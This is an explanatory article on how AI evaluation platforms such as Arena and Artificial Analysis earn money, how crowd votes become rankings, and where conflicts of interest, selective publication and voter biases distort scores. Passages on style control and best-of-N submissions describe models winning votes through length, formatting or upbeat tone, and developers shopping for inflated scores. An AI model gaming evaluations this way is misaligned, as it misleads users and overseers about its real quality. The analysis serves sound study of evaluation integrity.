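# AI evaluation platforms whose operators profit from activity rather than accuracy

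## What are these platforms, and who pays them?

AI evaluation platforms test AI models and publish or sell the results. Universities and public institutes run some of them, and companies run several of the best known. Those companies earn mostly activity-based revenue, which grows with the number of tests, votes, conversations, reports or users they handle, whether or not the scores are accurate. Accuracy here means how closely a published score or ranking matches the quality that the operator (the company or group that runs the platform) claims to measure.

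Three kinds of business fit this description. One kind, the crowd-vote arena, asks the public to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The largest is Arena, a San Francisco company formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. It ranks models for text, code, images, video and long multi-step tasks. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and companies looking to buy AI use them to draw up a shortlist.

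Commercial benchmark providers run models through fixed sets of tasks, publish the scores, and also sell tests, data or analysis. Artificial Analysis, a prominent provider, is best known for its "Intelligence Index", which combines many tests into one number per model. It keeps adding other indexes, including a Cyber Index launched in September 2026 that combines three benchmarks of how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The launch partners were Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel. IBM and NVIDIA also build models, so the index may score models made by its own partners.

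Journalists use both kinds of ranking. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026), in the French trade paper Le Monde Informatique, draws on Arena's ranking and Artificial Analysis's index for a "barometer" of the first week of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led both. OpenAI's models did better in Artificial Analysis's standardised tests than in Arena's user votes. This gap can be explained without misconduct, because the tests count solved tasks while the votes count preferences.

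Bounty platforms connect organisations with people who earn money by finding flaws in their systems. HackerOne started with ordinary software. A company offers a reward, outside researchers look for security holes, and the first to report a real one is paid. Model developers have since adopted the method, and in 2024 Anthropic began paying researchers through HackerOne for prompts that got past its models' safeguards. These programmes produce lists of flaws, with no ranking of models, and the main reader is the developer who has to fix them. But a developer can also point to the programme as a sign that its model is safe, and the number of reports then works like a score.

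### From a vote to a score

Arena ranks models using battles, in which a user types a prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names.

To turn millions of battles into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from the 1950s for ordering things that people have compared only in pairs. It gives each model a single number, R, and assumes that the difference between two models' numbers fixes the chance that a user prefers one to the other:

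P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the users' actual votes most probable. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings, and it gives a model with a 400-point lead ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

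Suppose A leads B by 50 points. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57, so users should prefer A in about 57 of every 100 battles, leaving ties aside. The formula also lets an operator rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 30 points and B leads C by 20, then A leads C by 50, so the formula again predicts 57%. This is convenient when there are hundreds of models, but it works only if users' tastes fit a single scale.

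The gaps at the top of the table are much smaller than 50 points. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first for 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points and the tenth model with 1501. By the formula, that 26-point gap means users would prefer the first model to the tenth in about 54% of battles. Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered the list that week in third place, with 1513, and pushed Meta's Muse Wonder, with 1511, down to fourth. With a two-point gap, Gemini 4 Neon would win roughly 503 of 1,000 battles between the two.

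Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and marks the ties that the intervals imply, so a careful reader would treat third and fourth place as tied. A company writing a launch announcement has less reason to do so. IT之家 also warns its readers that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. LMArena's own sales language has been broader, promising to show "how models actually perform in practice". The same ranking could accurately record what users like and still be a poor guide to which model gets the facts right.

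### Who pays, and for what

| Kind of platform | Example | Who pays | For what unit | Who gets results free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-vote arena | Arena | Model developers and other companies | The volume of testing: campaigns, battles, votes, prompts | Everyone, for the public ranking |
| Commercial benchmark provider | Artificial Analysis | Companies that build or buy AI | Subscriptions to data and reports; commissioned tests | Everyone, for the public scores |
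| Bounty platform | HackerOne | The organisation whose system is under test | A subscription or platform fee, often with a percentage of each bounty | Usually nobody, unless the customer agrees to disclose a report |

Voters pay Arena nothing, and Arena does not pay them. Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena, says they come for "free access to the newest and most powerful models", often before general release. Other arenas also offer voters free access instead of payment. Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers, opened a vote-based ranking in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a product manager there saying that contributors see unpaid voting as a perk because the models they get to use typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Design Arena had about 5.3 million users in August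 2026, but according to the research firm Sacra, nearly all its revenue comes from business customers, including developers that buy private evaluations, preference data and launch-day benchmarking.

An arena depends on model developers to buy its voters' judgments and to make the new models that attract those voters.

Arena sells a service called AI Evaluations. In the September 2025 post that launched it, LMArena offered developers and enterprises in-depth evaluations based on its users' feedback, samples of the underlying data so that customers could check the findings, and guaranteed delivery times. The post lists no prices, though it mentions "flexible pricing" for nonprofits and for models with downloadable weights. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they consume, according to The Next Web. Sacra, an outside analyst, writes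 that revenue rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that a customer runs, which is consistent with what Angelopoulos said. If Sacra is right, a developer that tests ten versions of a model brings Arena much more revenue than a developer that tests one.

Nobody has to pay to appear in the public ranking. In its post, LMArena promises to evaluate all publicly released models by the "same fair methodology regardless of any commercial interest" and to keep the ranking free to read. Customers can also have unreleased versions tested under code names, on terms that have caused a good deal of argument. In the same post, LMArena commits a "sizable portion" of sampling (the choice of which models appear in battles) to public and open-source models, but it doesn't give a figure. The figure matters because each battle takes up a user's attention, and the paid service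 relies on the same users.

Angelopoulos says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that hire people to label data and grade answers for model developers. By his account, customers mainly pay for feedback to improve their next models, and the public rank comes free. This is less worrying than paying for a rating, but the same company still sells the feedback and publishes the rank, and its customers care about both.

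### How Arena became a business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both postdoctoral researchers there, later founded the company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised the project and also co-founded the software company Databricks. Arena was already testing models privately before it became a business. By late April 2025, according to its blog index, users had cast more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models, and the site had run over 300 tests of models before their release.

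The project became a company that same month. "We haven't fully worked out the business model," LMArena wrote, adding that AI companies wanted access to neutral and reliable evaluation. In May the company announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. The round valued the company at $600 million, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025). In its announcement, the company promised that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust".

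LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and by December they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $30 million. In January 2026, Felicis and UC Investments led a further funding round of $150 million, which valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to Reuters. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) reports 50 million votes and more than 400 new model evaluations since the seed round. The company shortened its name to Arena later in January.

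On 29 June 2026, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the paid service's launch. An annualised figure scales a recent period up to a year, so this one represents about $8 million a month. For a business with fixed subscriptions, that would be a fair forecast. For one that charges by consumption, it is closer to a measure of current use, and revenue falls if developers test less next quarter. The post also reports more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in total, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The number of votes had grown more than twenty-fold in fourteen months.

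Arena raised its latest round in October 2026, taking in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report on the investment news site HedgeCo, lists Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital among the new investors and Andreessen Horowitz and Felicis among the returning ones. Arena's three announced rounds total $450 million. Some of these investors also own stakes in the companies Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round at Anthropic in 2025. These stakes create a conflict of interest that would exist even if Arena charged nobody for a test.

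Arena had fewer competitors by then. Yupp, another start-up that had users pick between models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. The Next Web concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left. That seems too strong given Design Arena and Scale AI's ranking, though neither has nearly as much standing with the press.

### What a conflict of interest does and does not establish

Arena ranks companies that are also its customers, as does any commercial benchmark provider that sells services to the developers it ranks publicly. A bounty platform that takes a percentage of each bounty earns more when its customers pay out more. Each of these operators has a conflict of interest, which one can establish from its pricing without examining any scores.

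The fees that Arena and Sacra describe depend on how much a customer tests, not on the rank its model reaches. An operator paid this way might publish good rankings for years despite the conflict of interest. Evidence that a score is wrong has to come from comparing it with an independent measure of the same quality, or from showing that the method behind it favours some entrants over others.

A wrong score also doesn't prove that money distorted it. Chatbot Arena was still a university project with no paid service when its researchers found that the length and formatting of an answer swayed votes. This distortion came from the tastes of unpaid volunteers. The researchers responded with "Style Control", a version of the ranking that tries to filter out such effects, and LMArena still presented it as a feature when it announced its seed funding. To attribute a distortion to the revenue model,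 one would need to know what the same operator would have published if someone else, or no one, had been paying.

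## When does a measuring company gain by being accurate?

Operators have a good answer to the worry that customers' money will bias their rankings. Model developers value a high place because readers trust the ranking. If readers learned that places were for sale, they would stop reading, and the operator would have nothing left to sell. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, made much the same argument when critics blamed them for the subprime mortgage crisis. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this argument with a formal model in *Rating the raters* and concluded that it holds only under certain conditions.

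The argument compares two sums of money. Write g for what an operator gains by favouring a customer, q for the chance that outsiders find out, and V for the future profit that the operator loses if they do. Honesty pays when

g < q × V

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flattering score secures a contract worth $5 million in profit, and that exposure would cost the operator $300 million. If outsiders catch one such favour in twenty, the expected loss is $15 million, which is more than the profit. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected loss is $3 million, and the operator gains by granting the favour. The break-even rate is one in sixty, or about 1.7%. An operator can therefore expect to profit from cheating even when exposure would cost it sixty times the gain, if few enough people are able to check.

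Repeating such favours strengthens the incentive to be honest only if the repetition leaves a pattern that makes the next favour easier to spot. Over fifty favours at q = 1%, the chance of at least one discovery rises to about 40%, but the company also collects gains until it is caught, so the comparison comes out the same as for a single favour.

The inequality leaves out conscience, the law and employees who talk to journalists. It describes an operator that cares only about profit, which is the right case for examining whether the business model alone protects accuracy.

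### What moves g, q and V

Noise in the scores lowers q. Third and fourth place in Arena's November ranking were two points apart, so an operator could have swapped them by adding only three points to the lower score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, three points change one model's expected win rate against the other by less than half a percentage point. An outsider with a separate pool of similar voters would need more than 50,000 head-to-head battles to distinguish that change from chance, at the usual threshold of two standard errors. Noise probably lowers V as well, since an operator could plausibly attribute the three points to sampling error.

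Defaults provide a check on bond ratings that most AI rankings lack. Defaults are public, so investors can look up how the borrower was rated. A model that deserved sixth place and got third won't fail in any comparable way. Bounty programmes are closer to bond ratings, because when an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, everyone has a reason to ask what the programme missed.

Secret test sets also lower q. Operators have a good reason to hide their questions, since developers could otherwise train on them, but outsiders can't rerun a test they can't see. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* compares two versions of an endlessly repeated rating game. If nobody can verify the ratings, the game has no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone) in which the agency reveals what it knows. If investors can verify a rating with some probability, however small,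 a patient enough agency reveals everything. Even occasional outside checks could therefore make a difference for operators with secret tests, but the smaller q is, the more an operator has to value future gains.

Fast growth can raise both V and g. An operator that expects to be ten times larger in three years has a lot to lose, so V is high. But g is also high if reaching that size depends on the customers it wins this year. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the theory, Jeon and Lovo (2013) describe their own model of a new agency that must reach a certain reputation within a limited time or leave the market. Such an agency can't credibly promise truthful ratings, and its ratings reveal little of what it privately knows. Start-ups that have to show rising revenue before their next funding round are in a similar position.

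The credit models leave out the fact that only one developer can hold each place in an AI ranking, which helps the operators' case. Lifting one customer pushes another down, and the customer that drops has the money, staff and motive to investigate, which raises q. It also reduces g, because the operator may lose one contract while securing another. Small developers and groups that release models free of charge get much less protection from this, since they buy little and can't easily afford 50,000 battles.

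All of this applies to an operator that knowingly favours a customer. Scores can also go wrong through selective publication, a preference for measurements that are easy to sell, or too little spending on quality control. In those cases there may be no lie for outsiders to find, so the fear of exposure gives the operator much less reason to be accurate.

### Deliberate favour

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that can lie. It assumes an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the company selling a bond (the issuer) pays for its rating. Half of all investments are good and never default, while the rest are bad and default with some probability. The agency posts a fee, receives a private signal that is usually right about whether the investment is good, and shows the issuer a report. The issuer pays only if it wants the report published. Nobody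 pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only for a good one, and g is the whole fee. If the investment later defaults, investors learn whether the agency reported what it had seen, and if it lied, they ignore its ratings from then on.

The agency inflates its ratings when the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. This is the inequality above, where q is the chance that a bad signal was right multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If those are 80% and 20% (invented figures again), q is 16%. Bolton and colleagues also model two periods, where the reputation at stake is the second period's profit. With q at 16%, the agency is honest in the first period only if the second period's profit is more than 6.25 times the first's. In the second period it always inflates, because it has no later profit to lose.

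An agency is more tempted to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, because those investors will pay more for a bond with a good rating and the agency can charge the issuer more. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflation in booms, when investors are more trusting and fewer bonds fail and expose inflated ratings. They also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring it large or repeat business. Better information has mixed effects, because it raises both the price of a good rating and the chance that an inflated one will be exposed.

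The result about large customers applies to AI better than the one about fees, since customers still owe Arena its fee when a score disappoints them. But an operator might want to keep a big customer, because a handful of companies release most of the models that readers want to compare, and losing one of them would hurt the operator.

In the model by Mathis and colleagues, as Jeon and Lovo explain it, investors don't know whether a rating agency is committed to telling the truth or does so only when it's profitable. Each rating that turns out well makes commitment look more likely and lets the agency charge more for the next good rating. If ratings of complex products bring in most of its income, an agency without that commitment always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough, because the fee is then worth more than the reputation it puts at risk. The risk of losing its reputation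 keeps the agency honest only when a large enough share of its income comes from other sources.

This is a problem for the operators' argument, because they would point to a long record of trust. Reputation is also least effective at keeping a company accurate when the company sells little besides evaluation. Scale AI also sells training data, which makes it look safer, but the buyers are often the developers it ranks, so that income could add to the temptation to favor them.

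Cole and Cooley (2014) are less pessimistic. *Rating Agencies* shows that reputation can keep ratings sound in equilibrium even when issuers pay for them. The disagreement is largely about which assumptions fit. In the work that Jeon and Lovo survey, reputation can sustain truthful ratings if a high rating doesn't earn the agency much more than a low one, if the agency's private information is seldom wrong, and if the agency is patient about building its reputation. They add that issuers who know their own quality must not already think the agency too truthful, since the weaker ones would stay away. AI evaluation operators do well on the fee condition but worse on the accuracy of their information, and the young companies among them do worse on patience.

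Reputation can also push a rater towards what people already believe. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* argues that "worrying about reputation is not the same as worrying about providing reliable ratings". Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano (2012) in which an agency that doubts its own evidence issues the rating most likely to match the outcome. When prior opinion is strong enough, the agency ignores its evidence. An operator whose new test ranks a famous model eleventh might well rework the test until the order looks sensible, even if no customer pays it to do so.

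### Selective publication

Ratings shopping means seeking several ratings and publishing or buying only the most favourable. It can produce biased ratings even when every rater is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model, as summarised by Jeon and Lovo, agencies always report what they find, but published ratings are still inflated.

Suppose two agencies rate a product whose true score is 50, and each is independently equally likely to rate it five points too high or five too low. Both are right on average. If the issuer publishes only the higher rating, readers see 45 when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time, and 55 otherwise. The average published rating is therefore 52.5. If the errors were twice as large, it would be 55. Raters disagree more about complex products, so issuers of those products have a wider range of ratings to choose from.

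Readers who knew how many ratings the issuer had sought could correct for the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on some readers failing to do so.

Competition between raters makes it easier for issuers to shop for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency serves the market better than two, because the second gives issuers another chance at a good rating and trusting investors act on it. In the model in *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010), agencies are also more prone to inflate ratings deliberately when they have a rival. On this theory, Arena's shortage of direct competitors is less of a problem than it sounds. But Bolton and colleagues also find that two honest agencies serve the market better than one that inflates, so the theory doesn't support monopoly in general.

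AI developers can shop for a good score even with a single operator. They can give one arena several private variants (unreleased versions under code names) and release the one that did best. The operator earns something on every variant. The threat of exposure doesn't deter it, because it can run each test impeccably and its records contain nothing false.

### Choosing what is easy to sell

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how paying people for work that can be measured may damage work that can't. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. Suppose there are two, and the employer pays a bonus for output on one but can't measure the other. The worker earns more by moving hours to the measured task and loses no pay for neglecting the other. A bigger bonus strengthens this incentive. If the employer needs both tasks done, a flat wage can work better than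 a bonus, even though one task is easy to measure.

An operator with activity-based revenue is in the worker's position. It could use a month of engineering time to handle more test campaigns, which would show up on the next invoices, or to find duplicate votes. Finding duplicates would improve the ranking by an amount no customer could measure, and might reduce the number of votes the operator has to sell. The analogy isn't perfect, because customers get some sense of quality and can leave, but they see volume much more clearly.

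More activity can also mean worse information. *Harvesting Ratings*, a study of online marketplaces, finds that making it easier to leave a rating brings in more ratings but less informative ones, and discourages new sellers from entering. Arenas make voting about as easy as it can be, which is a reason to be careful about treating vote counts as a sign of quality, though it doesn't prove that the votes are uninformative.

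Customers may also care about what a test covers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this as evaluator capture, the bending of an evaluator's work towards the interests of those it evaluates. In their model the weight of a test item j is

ω_j = ω_j⁰ + λ × ℓ × a_j

Here ω_j⁰ is the item's weight without interference, and ℓ is a developer's effort to influence the design. a_j records whether the item suits that developer's strengths, and λ measures how open the design process is to influence. The developer earns more from a higher score but pays for its effort, so a little extra lobbying is worth more when more depends on the score and when λ is larger.

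Suppose developer A scores 90 on coding and 70 on factual knowledge, while B scores 76 and 86. With equal weights, B wins by 81 to 80. If coding counts for 60%, A wins by 82 to 80. All four underlying scores are correct, and either weighting would be easy to defend. Esposito and Zhang suspect that real capture happens mostly through the choice of items, which includes which capabilities a test covers and when an operator retires questions that have become unflattering.

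Their proposition follows almost directly from its assumptions, so it is better read as a careful statement of the worry than as evidence for it. It also concerns the developers' incentives, leaving out the operator's income and taking λ as given, although λ is what one would most like to explain. An operator that depends on a few large customers may well have a higher λ than a university does, but the model doesn't address this.

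### Too little spending on quality control

Esposito and Zhang's second result applies more directly to operators. Reliable scores benefit buyers, researchers and regulators, most of whom pay nothing, so an operator captures only a fraction of the value of making its scores more reliable. Suppose a thorough check of a benchmark costs $1 million and is worth $8 million to everyone who relies on the scores. An operator that captures 10% of that value would get back only $0.8 million, so it skips the check. This can happen without the operator favouring anyone or knowing what it has missed.

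Esposito and Zhang also expect the cost to rise. Questions that every leading model answers correctly can't distinguish between the models, so operators need harder ones, which few people can write. They use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. All of them earned more per hour on average from such tasks than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data fit the argument, though micro1 sells this kind of labour and has an interest in the conclusion.

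Charging for tests whatever the result can discourage careful work. Bolton and colleagues consider an agency that collects its fee before it starts work. Because it already has the money, it has no reason to lie or to work hard. If the agency can choose how much to spend on accuracy after the issuer has paid, and the contract can't specify that accuracy, the agency spends as little as possible. Issuers foresee this and don't hire it. Arena's customers buy repeatedly, which should reduce the problem, but only to the extent that they can tell good measurement from bad.

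*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) comes closest to a model of activity-based revenue. Its operator is an online marketplace that labels sellers good or bad and takes a commission on every sale. Good sellers deliver the goods, and bad ones keep the money without delivering. Buyers see the label, which may be wrong, and buy if they expect to gain on average. Sellers gradually copy whichever behaviour earns more, until the proportions of good and bad sellers stabilise.

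If accuracy costs nothing to change, the marketplace earns more by recognising more of the good sellers and, up to a limit, by labelling bad sellers as good. In an example using the payoffs from one of Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's illustrations, the marketplace recognises 90% of good sellers. If it raises the share of bad sellers it labels as good from 10% to 40%, the proportion of good sellers falls from about 91% to 88%, while total sales rise by less than half a percent. When that share reaches just under 42%, the market collapses because honest selling is no longer profitable and buyers stop trusting the labels.

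The reputation argument holds in this model, but only up to the accuracy the marketplace needs to keep its buyers. Beyond that, it has little reason to improve. When accuracy costs money, the marketplace may even profit from spending money to make its labels less precise.

In the same model, a marketplace that can set its own commission because sellers have nowhere else to go may earn the most by charging high fees and investing in accuracy, since the fees would otherwise drive out the good sellers. Arena has few rivals and sets its own prices, so it might be in this position. Unlike the marketplace, it takes no cut when a reader buys access to a model, so it has less incentive to overrate models.

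### A simulated market for evaluations

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market with many of these actors. Six model developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers interact over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has true abilities in six areas, from coding to safety, and each benchmark weights those areas differently. Every round, the evaluator takes a noisy measurement of each developer and publishes that developer's best score so far. Consumers choose partly by the published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the true abilities. The researchers can therefore compute the gap between score and satisfaction, which nobody can observe in a real market. Decisions follow fixed rules in some runs, while language models play the developers, the funders and the regulator in others.

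In their main study's runs with language models, when the evaluator switched from public to secret test questions, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three. It widened where the secret questions happened to reward skills that developers had already built up. On a clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, credit shifted from medical knowledge towards general reasoning, and scores rose though the models hadn't changed. Which benchmarks behave this way depends on weights that the researchers chose, so the finding is a reason to check real secret tests but doesn't show which of them have this problem.

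Dave and colleagues also use the simulation to study conflicts of interest, and name Arena and Scale AI's ranking as real cases. The evaluator charges developers for each submission and sells early access, while developers benefit from best-of-N selection, testing N versions and publishing only the best result. The researchers ask whether this harms consumers. They suggest that richer developers submit more often and get inflated scores, funders mistake those scores for quality, and money goes to whoever submits most aggressively. This is evaluator capture through selective publication, and it doesn't require anyone to falsify a score.

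Dave and colleagues ran only a small-sample comparison, which doesn't establish whether selling submissions makes the market more or less concentrated. Concentration changed in one direction when fixed rules made the decisions and in the other when language models did. The simulation also can't show that paid evaluation distorts real rankings, because best-of-N selection inflates noisy scores by construction. Dave and colleagues call it "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor".

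## What do crowd votes measure, and what can more votes fix?

Arena's voters come for free access to models, and nobody pays them or grades their votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the Berkeley project deliberately kept voting easy and gave voters no rules for judging answers. Voters can pick a winner, a tie or "both are bad". Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single question. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models.

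The same ranking combines votes on dinner recipes with votes on safe doses of medicine. People who ask for a recipe can judge two suggestions well, because liking the recipe is most of what matters. But someone who asks about a safe dose probably doesn't know the answer, and may well pick the more confidently worded reply.

### How often voters agree with experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the crowd's votes on 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, spending three to five minutes per battle and checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap between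 the crowd and the experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

The crowd also got the order of the models right but understated the gap between them. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. Those rates correspond to a rating lead of about 250 points for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the experts. But these comparisons were easy because they paired a strong model with a weak one. Today's top ten models are within 26 points of each other, and the crowd may be much worse at telling two strong models apart.

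*Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, reports lower agreement. Three experts agreed with users on 68% of 100 sampled votes, excluding ties. Chance agreement would be 50%. With only 100 votes, the true figure could plausibly be between 59% and 77%.

Surge AI is far more negative. It re-graded 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. Surge sells human evaluation to the same developers as Arena, so it gains if they lose trust in unpaid voters. If ties don't count, random votes would disagree with Surge's graders about half the time, so the 52% figure would mean that the votes contain no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley and *Search Arena* results. Where it gives the figure,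 Surge doesn't explain how it picked the votes, who graded them or how it treated ties. Its examples show that wrong answers can win, but the 52% is a poor estimate of how often they do.

Other evidence suggests that voters often fail to notice errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which weren't about facts. Twelve responses made factual claims, nine of those contained an error, and two users chose the option with the most mistakes. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities helped when language models were the evaluators, but the improvement for crowd workers wasn't significant. If people had noticed the errors and forgiven them, a separate accuracy score should have helped.

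Arena itself reported the largest check in July 2026, in which a system of AI search agents checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. It found that 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true. Answers in those battles averaged five claims each. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one, but errors probably cluster, which would make the real share lower. Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual than others, and Arena calls preference and factuality "largely orthogonal". Preference scores had risen over time at nearly every developer, but only OpenAI had also steadily improved its models' factuality.

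A weak correlation across models means that a buyer can't infer factual accuracy from a high Arena score. It doesn't mean that voters prefer falsehoods, since voters are right to reject a model that refuses to answer, even though it makes no false claims. Arena now offers a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%, though readers have to switch it on. Arena deserves some credit for publishing such results, since they make its default ranking look less useful.

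### Style, and the attempt to subtract it

Chatbot Arena's answer to the pull of length and formatting was Style Control, which LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, released in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add differences in style to the Bradley–Terry regression. With length as the only style feature, the model becomes

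P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths on a natural-log scale, where one unit equals about 174 rating points. To calculate z, the researchers first divide the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. They then rescale z so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers. The coefficient γ measures how much voters favour length.

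The regression can estimate γ because the same two models meet many times and their answers vary in length. If A usually wins half its battles against B but wins more when its answer is longer, γ is positive. The adjusted score then estimates how each model would do if both answers were equally long. Arena's version also adjusts for the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

Arena's published coefficient for length in 2024 was 0.249, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a research project that rates models by the same method. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had 28% better odds of winning, equivalent to 43 rating points. *RSI Arena* found coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39 in two stages of its own voting, with margins of error wide enough to include Arena's figure. When Li and colleagues applied style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped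 below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's ranking has applied style control by default since May 2025.

Voters show the same tastes on a government-run arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, which the French culture ministry operates with the state's digital directorate. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8% higher odds. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's because the study scales the differences in another way. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the models by ten places or more. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one of Mistral's large models from third place to 24th.

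Tone also affects votes. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) had a language model label the tone of Arena answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Some of that lead may reflect quality, since better models may also be more cheerful. The label combines enthusiasm and encouragement, so it doesn't measure how much voters reward flattery in particular. When the researchers controlled for tone and emoji, Grok-3 fell, and so did an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. LMArena described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

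Style control can remove the effects only of features that someone has measured. Of the features Zilinskas and colleagues highlight, varied vocabulary had the strongest link to winning, at 17% better odds, but it isn't one of the four that Arena controls for. A developer that trains its models on votes can find habits that appeal to voters but that nobody has measured yet.

The adjustment can also remove too much. Some answers are long because they are complete, or because the model worked through a problem step by step. A model whose answers run one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would lose 43 points to style control. If half of the advantage of longer answers comes from their being better, about 22 of those points reflected quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

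Style control also doesn't correct for errors that voters miss. If two answers have the same length and layout and one of them is false, the regression has no style difference to adjust for. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made them a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

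### Precision and bias

According to Arena's *FAQ*, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." The part about reliability is correct in a narrow statistical sense. If two models are evenly matched, the standard error of the measured win rate after n votes is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 1,000 votes between two models, the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. Each percentage point there equals about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating gap between the models is 11 points. It falls to 3.5 points with 10,000 votes and 1.1 points with 100,000.

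Now suppose the two models are equally good, but A writes longer answers and voters like length for its own sake. A wins 53% of the battles instead of 50%, which puts it 21 points ahead.

| Votes | Standard error, rating points | A's measured lead on average | 95% interval around that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 21 | −1 to 42 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 21 | 14 to 28 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 21 | 19 to 23 |

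The correct difference between the models is zero. With 1,000 votes, the confidence interval barely includes zero, and a careful reader would call the models tied. With 100,000 votes, the interval is narrow and excludes zero. More votes improve precision, which is part of accuracy, but they don't reduce the bias. Arena's confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so readers can't see the bias in them.

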